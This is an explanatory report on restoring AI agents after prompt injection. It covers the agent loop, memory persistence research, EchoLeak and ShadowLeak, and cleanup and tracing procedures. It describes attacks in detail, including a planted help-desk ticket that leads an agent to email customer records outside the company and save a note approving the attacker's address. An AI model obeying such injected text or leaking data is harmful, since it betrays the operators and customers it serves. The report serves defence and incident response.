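# Criteria for restoring a compromised AI agent to service after prompt injection

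## What does it mean for an agent to be compromised, and to be restored?

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it take actions, such as sending messages, buying things or running code. Many agents read text written by strangers, such as emails, web pages and support tickets. An attacker can put instructions in that text, and the model will sometimes follow them instead of the instructions of the people who run or use the agent. This is called prompt injection, a name that dates from 2022 according to David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

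An operator who discovers a prompt injection attack will probably switch the agent off. Switching it back on is a harder decision, because someone has to settle what needs cleaning, what needs testing, which tools the agent gets back and who signs off. Because of how an agent works, the usual rules for a hacked computer help only in part.

### The agent loop

An agent runs in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user, which ends the loop, or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. One user request can take hundreds of passes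 through the loop.

A model's context is the text it is given at any moment. In Codex, each new prompt within a task begins with the whole of the previous one. Bolin explains that the requests are stateless, so the program sends the history again every time. The model's only information about earlier steps is what the prompt contains.

People usually aren't watching when an agent is compromised. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) includes this in its working definition of an agentic system, in which human oversight is much less frequent than the system's actions. By the time anyone checks, an agent may have taken dozens of steps based on one injected paragraph.

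In an invented example, a company's help desk uses an agent that reads customer tickets, retrieves help pages, keeps notes between sessions, sends email and issues refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The first prompt holds the company's instructions, the agent's notes and the ticket. The model requests the order record and then the help page on returns, and the program fetches each one and adds it to the prompt. The model then requests a refund, which the payment system pays, and drafts an email to the customer. The prompt now holds text from the company, the customer, a database and a website, one after the other.

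### Instructions and data in one stream

Nothing in the text that the model reads is an instruction in the way that a line of program code is. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's input as a single flattened sequence of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), with no structural division between instructions and data. David C makes the same point more bluntly, saying that the model only ever predicts the next token.

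Developers try to mark the difference between instructions and data. Codex gives each item in its initial prompt a role, and Bolin lists the roles in decreasing order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant. Developers can also train a model to prioritize instructions over text in the data that looks like an instruction. David C objects that these methods impose a distinction that isn't built into the underlying technology. They can lower the odds that the model obeys a customer's ticket as if the company had written it, but they don't isolate the ticket from the company's instructions.

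Security specialists distinguish between direct and indirect prompt injection. In direct injection, according to an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, a user enters the malicious content into the system. In indirect injection, the attacker may have no access to the system and plants the text in something the agent will read later. David C gives the example of a job applicant who, without the recruiter noticing, hides a line in a CV that tells the recruiter's screening software to approve the application.

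A ticket planted in a help desk queue is an indirect attack. Although a customer who writes a ticket is in some sense a user of the agent, the agent works for the company, and the ticket is material for it to handle. Attackers can also use channels that are less obviously public. IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026) describes attacks that hide instructions in logs, alerts and monitoring data, which a company would normally regard as its own.

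### Failed attempt, one-session hijack, lasting compromise

Suppose an attacker files a ticket containing planted text. The support agent opens the ticket, looks up customer records and emails them to an address outside the company. It then saves a note for its future sessions listing that address as an approved destination for customer records. It issues no improper refunds, though it had permission to issue refunds.

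That sequence is the worst of three possible outcomes. The attack could have failed, with the agent treating the planted text as part of a complaint and carrying on. It could have worked for one session only, with the agent sending the email but saving no note. In the third outcome, which happened here, the attack leaves something behind, such as the saved note, that can steer the agent again.

A test needs a definition of a successful attack, and "the model was influenced" is too loose. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses a stricter one. Each test gives the agent a legitimate task and plants an instruction to do something else where the agent will encounter it. The agent counts as hijacked if it completes the attacker's task.

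A Microsoft playbook on prompt abuse describes a mild case of influence that ends with the session. A finance analyst asks an AI tool to summarise a news article, and hidden text in the link tilts the summary. The tool runs no code and sends no data. The misleading summary may lead to a bad decision, but nothing in the scenario stays in the tool to affect the next article. However, the damage can outlast the influence on the agent. If the support agent had emailed the customer records without saving a note, the records would still have been leaked.

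Memory makes lasting compromise possible. Dash and colleagues distinguish short-term memory, which has no effect once a session ends, from long-term memory, which the agent stores and retrieves in later sessions. An attacker who relies on short-term memory has to get the planted text in front of the model every time, while one who reaches long-term memory needs only one successful write. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that misstates where a user wants invoices sent. An agent without memory may leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may save the instruction as a user preference and apply it to every later invoice.

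*What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes how an attack arrives from how long it lasts. Both direct and indirect attacks may end with the session or outlive it. An attack that outlives the session has four stages. Hostile content enters (injection), some form of it stays in storage (persistence), a later session loads it into the context (incorporation), and it changes what the agent does (activation). The content can persist in its original wording, as a summary, or as a note in the agent's own words.

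Their experiment comes close to testing whether restarting a compromised agent would help. They built 486 cases in simulated shopping, travel and finance settings and ran them on five models. In each case they exposed the agent to hostile content, ended the session, and discarded the conversation, keeping only the stored state. Then they opened a new session with an innocent request. On average, the agents wrote the hostile material to storage in 77.4% of cases. When they did, later sessions loaded it 86.3% of the time, and when it was loaded, it changed the agent's behaviour 64.6% of the time. Overall, the attack succeeded in 41.9% of cases. The success rate was 73.6% for planting a false fact, 35.5% for redirecting the agent's actions, and 6.8% for shifting its preferences.

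The researchers designed both the attacks and the sandbox behind those figures, so the figures don't measure how often this happens to working agents. They do show that restarting a compromised agent is not enough to repair it.

Yang and colleagues found that an agent usually stored planted text in memory even when it had not obeyed it, which complicates sorting incidents into the three outcomes. They planted text in one tool result during the first task of a series, then followed the agent through the later tasks, using five different memory systems. In 93 series run on the model GPT-5.6-Luna, the attack succeeded immediately in 21% to 25% of runs, depending on the memory system. Some version of the planted text ended up in memory about 98% or 99% of the time in four of the systems and 61% of the time in the fifth, as judged by a language model that counted reworded and partial copies.

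Some of the attacks that appeared to fail succeeded later. When the researchers tuned the planted text to suit each memory system, attacks on one system, Graphiti, succeeded immediately in 4 of 93 runs (4.3%). In 28 runs (30.1%), the agent carried out the attacker's aim in at least one later task. An investigator who looked only at the first session would have recorded 89 failed attempts.

Stored text doesn't always do harm. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation, agents using a system called Letta still stored the planted text in 96% of runs but never acted on it. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) calls the general pattern a "sleeper", in which the poisoned memory need not hijack any tool at once but can influence how the agent handles files, runs code or uses tools in later sessions.

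Until someone has checked the agent's storage, a finding that the attack failed applies only to one session. The definition of a compromised agent should therefore include both an agent that has acted on injected content and an agent whose stored state may still contain some. Injected content here means the attacker's text and every copy, summary or note made from it. The support agent meets both conditions.

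### How this differs from a stolen account or malware

When an outsider steals the password or key to an account, responders disable the account or change the password, which closes that way in. When an attacker installs malware on a machine, responders find the program and delete it. In both cases the attacker has, or has left behind, something that plainly doesn't belong.

There is much less to find in the support agent. The attacker never logged in, and the program that runs the loop is the one the company installed. The model's weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how it responds to text, are the same as they were the day before. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) makes this point about agents that write untrusted content to memory, where a single injection can affect later sessions "without crossing a training gate". An exception would be if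 the company later trained a model on the poisoned records. Otherwise, comparing the model before and after the incident would show no difference, and the model that returns to service is the same one that followed the instructions in the ticket.

The harmful actions look ordinary as well. The support agent sent the customer records through its own email account, using a tool it uses all day and permissions the company gave it. An access log would show an authorised agent sending an authorised email. IANS likewise notes that hijacked agents may act on an attacker's content with their authorised permissions. David C applies an older computer security term, "confused deputy", which means a component with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. David C argues that a language model is an "inherently confusable" deputy, and that an attacker could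 at worst do whatever they could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

The categories can overlap. In a set of new tests, CAISI frequently got agents with command-line access to a computer to follow planted instructions, including one to download and run a program from an untrusted source. An agent that does this has let malware onto the computer, so its operator has to clean up both the agent and the computer.

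### What restoration decides

Incident response is the standard approach to security breaches. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) describes its stages for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Containment stops the incident from spreading. Eradication removes the attacker's footholds and ways in, for example by deleting malware, disabling breached accounts and dealing with the weaknesses the attacker exploited. Recovery returns systems to normal operation and confirms that they work.

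Containment is the easy part for the support agent, because the company can switch it off or at least cut its access to email. Eradication starts with removing the misleading note and extends to anything else the ticket affected. This work, together with undoing the effects of the attack and making a repeat less likely or less harmful, is called remediation. None of these steps by itself returns the agent to service.

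Restoration is the decision to give an agent back its live inputs, tools and permissions, in whole or in part. For a partial restoration, a company could let the agent read tickets and draft replies while a person sends the emails, or let it send email but not issue refunds. The company could also decide that the agent should not come back in its old form.

Nelson and colleagues recommend that responders check any restored system for signs of compromise, fix the root causes of the incident, and verify that the restoration was correct and adequate before the system goes back into production. They also expect the organisation to use criteria to decide when to declare the end of recovery. If a server was compromised because it lacked a security update, responders can fix the root cause by installing the update. For the support agent, a large part of the root cause is that its model processes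 the company's instructions and a stranger's ticket as one stream of text, and it will still do so after the agent returns to service.

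## How does removing injected content differ from patching a software flaw?

To patch a conventional software flaw, developers find the faulty code, change it, confirm that the input that exploited it no longer works, and distribute the corrected version. SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases, is a useful example because its name suggests it is related to prompt injection. According to David C, many security professionals with a background in web applications assume the two are alike.

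Programs use a language called SQL to send commands to databases. Suppose the help desk company also has a web page where customers type in an order number to track their parcel. A careless developer wrote code that pastes whatever the customer types into an SQL command. A customer who types 1047 sees order 1047. But an attacker can type a fragment of SQL that the database runs as part of the command, making the page display everyone's orders.

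To patch the page, the developer replaces the line that pastes the customer's text into the command with a parameterised query. The program then sends the database a command with a gap for the order number, and supplies the customer's text separately as a value. The database determines the structure of the command before it fills the gap, so nothing in the gap can change what the command does. If the attacker tries again, the database searches for an order whose number is that fragment of SQL and finds none. The company then installs the new code on its servers and checks that each one runs the right version.

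The developer needs only a short test of the patched line. A parameterised query prevents the database from treating the customer's text as an instruction, whatever the text is, so there is no need to try many other fragments. Another page might contain the same mistake, but developers can search the code for it.

### Why language models have no parameterised query

In an article published by the UK National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that a language model takes in instructions and data as one stream, so a defence has no difference between them to enforce. Databases handle commands and values differently, and a parameterised query enforces that difference. The standard defences against several other old attacks, such as those that smuggle code into a web page or a computer's memory, also enforce such a difference.

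The company therefore cannot pass the ticket to the support agent separately from the rest of the prompt. David C agrees that markers around the ticket can make an attack harder, but they are only more text in the same prompt.

David C concludes there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection. Organisations should therefore reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and manage the risk that remains. If a system can't tolerate that risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

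The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, treats it as already known that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case, though he adds that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. A reader objected in the comments that the paper behind the claim concerns jailbreaks, in which users persuade a model to break its own rules, and that a different architecture might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. The objection to "impossible" seems fair, but it doesn't help an operator who has to decide this week whether to restore an agent, because the agent will still run on a model with the current architecture.

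### Four parts of an injection incident

Because an injection incident has no single faulty line of code to repair, it helps to divide it into four parts: the injected content, the route by which it arrived, the model's tendency to obey such text, and the authority the agent held. Each part has its own remedy, and a company can apply one thoroughly and still leave the rest of the problem in place.

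| Part | In the support agent | Remedy | What remains if the company does nothing else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | The ticket and the saved note | Delete every copy | The next planted ticket can work in the same way |
| Route | The ticket queue | Close it or filter it | Planted text that gets past the filter, and the note already in memory |
| Tendency | The model sometimes follows instructions in a ticket | Reduce it with training, standing instructions or classifiers | A smaller chance of success per attempt, and the note |
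| Authority | Access to customer records, email and refunds | Remove or limit it | An agent that attackers can still hijack, for a smaller reward |

If the company deletes the ticket and switches the agent back on, the note in the agent's memory still lists the attacker's address as an approved destination for customer records, so a later session could send more records there without a new attack. If the company finds and deletes the note too, the agent is in the same condition as before the attack. It runs on the same model, reads tickets from anyone, and can look up records, send email and issue refunds. The attacker still has the records from the first attack and can file another ticket. This is like deleting the attacker's request from the order page's server log without fixing the faulty line of code.

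The company can't close the ticket queue, because reading tickets is the agent's job, but it could filter the queue. David C warns against filters that look for known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways. More sophisticated filters use a classifier, a model trained to distinguish hostile text from ordinary text. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that these filters don't usually catch fully developed attacks, which increasingly resemble con artists' stories. One attack that outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025 looked like a routine email about a restructuring, and it worked in half of the tests. To catch a message like that, a filter has to detect a lie, often without the facts that would expose it.

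A filter can also block injections but leave the agent unable to complete most of its tasks. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a test of PromptGuard, a detection tool that discards any email or document it flags, including any content the agent needed. Under one attack on a small model, PromptGuard blocked slightly more injections than a training-based defence, but the agent it protected completed only 16.19% of user tasks.

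Training targets the model's tendency to follow planted instructions. Developers expose the model to such instructions and reward it for ignoring them and finishing the task. After an incident, they can add the recorded attack to the training material, but in research reported by Help Net Security, the larger of two attack collections gave less protection against unfamiliar attacks. The researchers used two automated tools to attack the same small model, then retrained the model separately on each tool's successful attacks, 7,132 from one and 4,282 from the other. They then tried three unfamiliar attacks on 40 tasks chosen for their vulnerability. The worst result was 19 hijacked tasks for the model trained on the larger collection and 11 for the other. They saw the same pattern in three of their four setups.

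The researchers attribute this partly to an attack tool's tendency to find one trick and reword it repeatedly. Their test was small, with forty tasks, and they picked tasks on which simple attacks had already worked. Still, if a model can learn so little about unfamiliar attacks from thousands of successful ones, it probably learns even less from one ticket from one incident.

The logic of a conventional patch carries over best to limits on the agent's authority. OpenAI compares an AI agent to a human customer service worker who can hand out refunds and gift cards. Employers expect that customers will sometimes deceive the worker, so they use ordinary software to cap refunds. The cap holds whatever the customer writes, just as the parameterised query does, because the program that enforces it never interprets the ticket. It limits the damage but doesn't prevent the hijack, and an attacker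 can still do anything below the cap.

In practice, most remediation will combine these remedies. In *When the Playbook Breaks*, Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026) contrast software vulnerabilities, where recovery usually ends with a patch, with AI systems, where it may require new standing instructions, revised filters, tighter permissions, more training or a newer model. They note that any of these can change the system's behavior in seemingly unrelated areas. A developer who changes one line of the order page can be fairly sure that the rest of the site still works, but a company that moves its support agent to a new model has to check again that it handles questions about kettles properly.

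### Do the providers expect a complete fix?

The companies that train the models are in the best position to reduce models' tendency to follow injected instructions, and the two that have published most on the subject don't claim to have removed it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" and said that no browser agent was immune. It had tested its browser extension against an automated attacker that got 100 attempts in each test environment. The attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone and 1.4% with new safeguards added. Anthropic wrote that even a 1% success rate is a meaningful risk, though it hopes eventually to build agents that can do high-value work without significant risk from prompt injection.

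In December 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company had just retrained the model behind Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, after an automated attacker found a new class of successful injections. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email caused the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI expects a continuous cycle of finding attacks and training against them to lower the risk over time, but says the nature of the problem makes deterministic guarantees difficult.

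The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects to comparing prompt injection with scams. It argues that users can learn to recognise a scam but only the provider can repair the model, so the comparison shifts responsibility onto people who can't fix the problem. The article is right that only the provider can retrain the model, but its criticism is less convincing against OpenAI's later advice about refund caps, which an employer can impose on a human or an agent.

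Attack success rates have since fallen sharply. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attack model that the company trained against defending models and then used to train GPT-5.6. One class of attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version. Only 0.05% of the attack model's direct injections worked on Sol. The support agent faces indirect injections, however, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that these succeeded much more often in OpenAI's tests, averaging 3.77% against Sol and 2.94% against a smaller version called Luna.

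The strongest evidence for the optimists comes from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on its browser agent succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. That result depends on two added layers of software, one that scans incoming text for hidden instructions and one that blocks dangerous actions. Without them, the attack success rate was 3.7%. The result is good news for anyone who runs the full system, but the model itself still has some tendency to obey planted text.

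Attackers succeed more often when they can try repeatedly, as anyone filing tickets with a help desk can. Schneier reproduces results from a wider test of indirect injection in which attackers succeeded against Opus 5 0.2% of the time with a single attempt and 2.0% of the time with 15. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 3.1% and 20.0%. Luna did far worse than Sol on this test, at 43.9% within 15 attempts, although it had done slightly better than Sol in OpenAI's own test. Even the models' ranking depends on which attacks the tester chose, which is a reason not to read any of these percentages as the chance of a breach at a particular company.

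In mid-2026, the view outside the providers was much the same. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software security foundation, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI.

### EchoLeak, a case with something to patch

Some injection attacks depend on an ordinary software flaw that developers can patch. The best documented example is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and files. The security firm Aim Security discovered the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025.

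*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public material. An outsider sends an employee an email containing planted text. Later the employee asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. The planted text causes Copilot to include an image in its answer, with confidential data written into the image's web address. The chat window loads the image automatically, so the request for the image carries the data to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

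Microsoft had three defences against the attack. A classifier was supposed to catch planted instructions, but the email looked like normal business correspondence and passed. A filter was supposed to remove outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them. The chat window could load images only from approved addresses, but one of those belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch a page from anywhere on request, and the attack used that service.

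The gaps in the link filter and the approved list are conventional flaws. Links follow a written format, so a developer can list every way of writing one and make the filter handle them all. A developer can also stop the Teams service from fetching arbitrary addresses. After those changes, the same leak would fail no matter how thoroughly the email had fooled the model, and an engineer could demonstrate that as the order page's developer did.

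The classifier is harder to repair. Microsoft could adjust it to catch the EchoLeak email, but an attacker could then write a different one. Changing the link filter would not affect the model's tendency to follow instructions in the text it reads, or Copilot's access to outside mail and internal files in the same session. Reddy and Gujral say that Microsoft began stripping the troublesome links and embedded images from outside content, and that it reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts. These options come closest to changing the design, but they make Copilot less useful because people often want it to read their outside mail.

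Reddy and Gujral expect four defences, all outside the model, to stop the automatic leak: a list of permitted web addresses, a strict rule about what the chat window may load, a controlled service for fetching images, and human review. They expect that labelling outside text as untrusted within the prompt would not be enough by itself. Their comparison is theoretical, and they didn't reproduce the attack or test any of these defences.

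Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes the attack as an extended variant of one already seen in a dozen products. He blames the combination of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and some way to send data out. Microsoft's patch removed one way to send data out, but an agent with all three can gain another whenever someone connects a new tool. The support agent could send data out through its email account from the start.

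EchoLeak is also an unusually simple case because Microsoft knew of no exploitation against customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The paper reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft had to patch the flaw but didn't have to trace stolen records or find poisoned notes.

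### Fixes that the deployer cannot inspect

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, about a month before the flaw became public. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that customers did not need to do anything. OpenAI likewise sent its retrained Atlas model to every user. This is an advantage over traditional patching, in which some customers install the update months late or never.

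The disadvantage is that the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent, has to take the fix on trust. It can't compare the old code with the new, and it may not know whether the provider changed a filter, the model or both. Even Reddy and Gujral, who studied EchoLeak, acknowledge that some of their conclusions are inferences because Microsoft's filters are proprietary. The deployer can run its own tests before and after the change, though it may not learn exactly when the change reached its account.

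Evidence of the attack can also be missing from the customer's own logs. ShadowLeak was a similar vulnerability in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, in which a planted email could lead the agent to send data from a user's inbox to an attacker's web address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the request might not appear in the user's browser or in the monitoring on the company's computers, because it left from the provider's servers. OpenAI received the report in June 2025 and fixed the problem in early August. A customer who searched its own logs during those weeks could have found no sign of the attack and wrongly concluded that none had occurred.

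The Frontier Model Forum calls agent security a shared responsibility, and when a company rents its model, the work divides roughly along the four parts. The provider can retrain the model and improve the filters that come with it. The company controls what the agent may read, what it may do, and what it has stored. A fix from the provider of the support agent's model would not remove the attacker's address from the agent's notes, where it is listed as an approved destination for customer records.

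## What has to be cleaned or rebuilt before the agent runs again?

The company has to find every place where the attacker's text survives and everything the agent did because of it. It should make copies before it deletes anything. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), an industry group's guide for security teams, recommends taking forensic copies before containment because some containment steps, such as resetting the agent's memory, can destroy evidence. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recommends containing the agent first by revoking its credentials, blocking its outgoing connections and stopping it from synchronising with other systems. The company can do both by cutting off the agent's email at once, which doesn't change its memory, and copying the memory before wiping it.

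*A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose et al., 2026) offers a way to judge how much repair an incident needs. If the agent only read data and the cause was a passing error, the operator can restart it from an earlier point in the conversation. But if the planted document is still in its mailbox, the agent will read it again after the restart. If the agent changed anything outside the conversation, restarting won't undo the change. The support agent sent an email and saved a note, and the ticket is still in the queue, so the operator has to deal with all three.

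### Ten places to check

Traces of the attack could remain in ten places. Some of the checks below use a hash, a short value that software computes from a file and that changes if the file changes.

| Place | How to inspect it | How to clean it | What counts as proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | Read the transcript of every session that contained the ticket or a copy | Archive the transcripts out of the agent's reach and start new sessions | The first prompt of a new session contains none of the old text |
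| Long-term memory | List every record straight from the database, including expired ones | Delete the bad records or rebuild the store | Neither the full list nor the agent's own searches return the record |
| Summaries | Check which records each summary drew on | Delete the summary and make a new one from clean records | Every record behind the new summary has passed inspection |
| Retrieval index and caches | Look for entries made from the ticket or its copies | Remove the source text, rebuild the index and empty the caches | Every entry matches an approved document |
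| Files and code | Compare them with the last trusted version | Restore that version, and rebuild the computer if the agent ran unknown code | The hashes match |
| System prompt and tool settings | Compare them with the approved copy | Reinstall the approved copy | The hashes match |
| Scheduled tasks | List each task with its creator and date | Delete tasks that came from the compromise | The remaining tasks match an approved list |
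| Other agents' memories | Find every agent that received a message or shared record | Clean each agent before reconnecting it | The old text doesn't return after reconnection |
| Credentials | List every key and password the agent could use or read | Revoke and replace them | The old ones no longer work |
| Records in outside systems | Compare the agent's action log with the outside system's log | Reverse the change, compensate for it or disclose it | The outside record is correct, or the company has documented the harm and told the people affected |

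Conversation history is a danger mainly when someone resumes an old session, because the model would then read the ticket again.

A retrieval index holds embeddings, which are numerical representations of text that let the agent search by meaning. If staff delete a help page, its embedding may stay in the index. In the Coalition for Secure AI's playbook for poisoned retrieval data, staff remove the suspect item from the index, review it by hand, then regenerate the embeddings and refresh the index.

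Settings and scheduled tasks need to be listed explicitly because some of them run before anyone types a request. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* names startup hooks and editor tasks, commands that run automatically when a program or folder opens. It recommends reinstalling an agent's add-ons from a list that specifies the exact version of each.

### Marking a record invalid doesn't remove it

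When someone corrects a record, many memory systems mark the old version invalid and keep it for later audits. The Coalition for Secure AI lets staff relabel poisoned memory records instead of deleting them, but a label helps only if the software that fetches memories acts on it.

Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested how five memory systems handle revoked policies. They stored an old policy that permitted a harmful action, marked it as revoked where the system allowed that, and added the policy that replaced it. Then they asked an ordinary question and gave the search results to an agent, with ten trials for each combination of nine scenarios and nine models. Two systems returned the revoked policy every time and ranked it above its replacement, although one, mem0, did so only after the researchers changed a default setting.

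Agents that received these search results took the harmful action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%). Telling the models to disregard outdated facts lowered the rate only to 37.2%, because nothing in the results showed which policy was outdated. The rate fell to zero when the researchers made the search skip revoked records.

Adding a correction in plain words also worked badly. When the researchers gave the systems text saying that a new policy replaced an old one, three of the five stored both without marking the old one as revoked. If the company adds a note that the attacker's address is not approved, the original note could remain alongside it and still look valid. The study mostly tested outdated company policies, but one scenario used a stored command to grant access, which is closer to what an attacker would plant.

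The company also can't rely on the memory system's routine upkeep to clear the note. *MemPoison* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers planted poisoned memories and then ran 10 to 40 rounds of harmless conversation while the system merged, updated and forgot records. The attack success rate stayed high throughout. Merging did more damage to the good memories than to the poisoned ones, and the agent's accuracy on normal work fell from 0.93 to 0.81.

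### Following the misleading note

Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from, including what wrote it, when, and what its writer had already read. If the company has complete provenance, it can trace the attack by starting a list with the injected item, finding everything that read an item on the list, and adding whatever each reader wrote afterwards. It repeats the last two steps until it finds nothing new.

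Suppose the attacker filed the ticket on 3 March, and staff switched the agent off on 12 March after noticing a strange scheduled task. The logs show these events:

| Date | What read the text or a copy | What it wrote afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | The nightly indexing program read the ticket | An entry in the index of past tickets |
| 5 March | The support agent read the ticket | The email containing customer records, the misleading note and a transcript |
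| 8 March | A summarising program read the week's notes | A summary that repeats the attacker's address |
| 10 March | The support agent read the summary while helping another customer | A reply to that customer and a weekly export of customer records to "approved destinations" |
| 11 March | The billing agent read the summary | A record in its own memory |

Staff would have missed the weekly export if they had searched only for the attacker's address, because the task contains the phrase "approved destinations" instead. That phrase is harmless until the agent looks up what it means.

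The reply to the other customer is also on the list, although it may be fine. Tracing finds everything the planted text could have influenced, so someone still has to read the reply and decide whether it is. The same applies to other notes from the 5 March session. Yang and colleagues write the memory after session *t* as *Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)*, where *Mₜ₋₁* is the memory before the session, *τₜ* is the full record of the session and *U* is how the memory system combines them. Because the system may write its notes from the whole session at once, planted text can enter a note about delivery times as easily as one about email addresses.

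Staff found the export first, so they have to trace backwards from it to the summary, the note and the ticket. Then they have to trace forwards from the ticket to find the index entry and the billing agent. They also shouldn't stop at the first stretch of normal behaviour, because an agent can behave normally for a while between harmful steps. El Hamraoui and colleagues built a tool that works backwards through an agent's steps and stops after a short run of normal ones. They acknowledge this problem, but they designed the tool on the assumption that it doesn't occur.

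Most companies will have worse records than these. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, calls rollback the rarest capability in the systems it covers. To undo the consequences of a bad record, an operator needs to know which actions relied on it, so the software has to log this when the agent acts. In the vast majority of the surveyed systems, an operator who discovers a poisoned record after an irreversible action has "no bounded set of decisions to repair". If the help desk company logged what its agent wrote but not what the agent read, the company would have to suspect everything the agent wrote from 5 March onwards.

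*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates tracing for groups of cooperating agents. The program maps which agent received what in each round, and a trained model searches the map for chains of harmful messages. The program then corrects the first harmful item in each chain and reruns, in order, the later steps that depended on it. In simulated groups where each agent passed its work to the next, attacks through poisoned retrieval data succeeded 29.3% of the time without a defence and 6.7% with PropGuard. For one set of prompt injections, the rate fell from 52.0% to 16.0%.

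Those are large improvements, but an agent that still follows the attacker in 16% of cases isn't clean. The researchers also trained their search model on simulated attacks whose true path they knew, and a company investigating a real incident doesn't know the path in advance. Rerunning steps is riskier for agents that take actions. A careless rerun of the 5 March session could email the customer records a second time.

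### Finding bad memories without good logs

A responder who doesn't know where the agent's memories came from can still test them by removing them. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reruns a recorded harmful event once for each memory the agent had retrieved, leaving out a different memory each time. A memory's influence is the harm score of the original event minus the harm score of the rerun without it, so a memory scores high if removing it prevents the harm. MemAudit gives a second score to memories that contradict similar ones, and removes the memories with the highest combined scores.

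The researchers tested MemAudit on an attack that plants memories through ordinary conversation. In one test, the poisoned memories made the agent give wrong answers to questions containing the word "food". In the other, they made a shopping agent buy a particular brand when a customer wanted a toothbrush. With GPT-4o, MemAudit cut the attack success rate from 70% to 0% in the first test and from 83.3% to 0% in the second. Deleting the same number of memories at random left the rates at 74.0% and 87.3%.

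The results depend heavily on how the two scores are weighted. Tan and colleagues gave the influence score a weight of 0.6. On the questions, GPT-4o still had a 34% attack success rate with a weight of 0.4 and 29% with a weight of 0.8. They report that 0.6 was best on the same tasks they used to measure success, so a company with a different agent can't assume 0.6 will work for it. The results for another model, DeepSeek, are also inconsistent. It still had a 10% attack success rate in the main results but 0% in a later table at the same level of poisoning.

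MemAudit also failed when too many memories were poisoned. On the questions, it worked when 20% of the memories were bad. At 25%, the attack on GPT-4o succeeded 60% of the time after cleaning, and at 50% it succeeded 90% of the time. Tan and colleagues explain that poisoned memories start to support one another, so removing one changes little while the others remain. They suggest rolling back the whole memory when poisoning is this dense. The same problem could occur on a small scale with the support agent, since its note and the weekly summary both contain the attacker's address, and removing only one of them in a rerun might make it look harmless.

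### Deleting records or rebuilding the store

Selective deletion keeps the agent's useful memories but can miss bad ones. Rebuilding the memory from clean sources removes even the bad memories that nobody has found, but the company loses whatever it can't reconstruct.

*memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for memory operations, includes a test of the trade-off between removing poison and keeping useful memory. The test puts 30 poisoned entries of five kinds into a memory store and applies a recovery procedure. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of poison removed and the share of useful memory kept, multiplied by a measure of how well the procedure prevents the poison from returning. Doing nothing and wiping the store both score zero. A procedure that removed 80% of the poison, kept 90% of the useful memory and prevented any return would score about 0.85.

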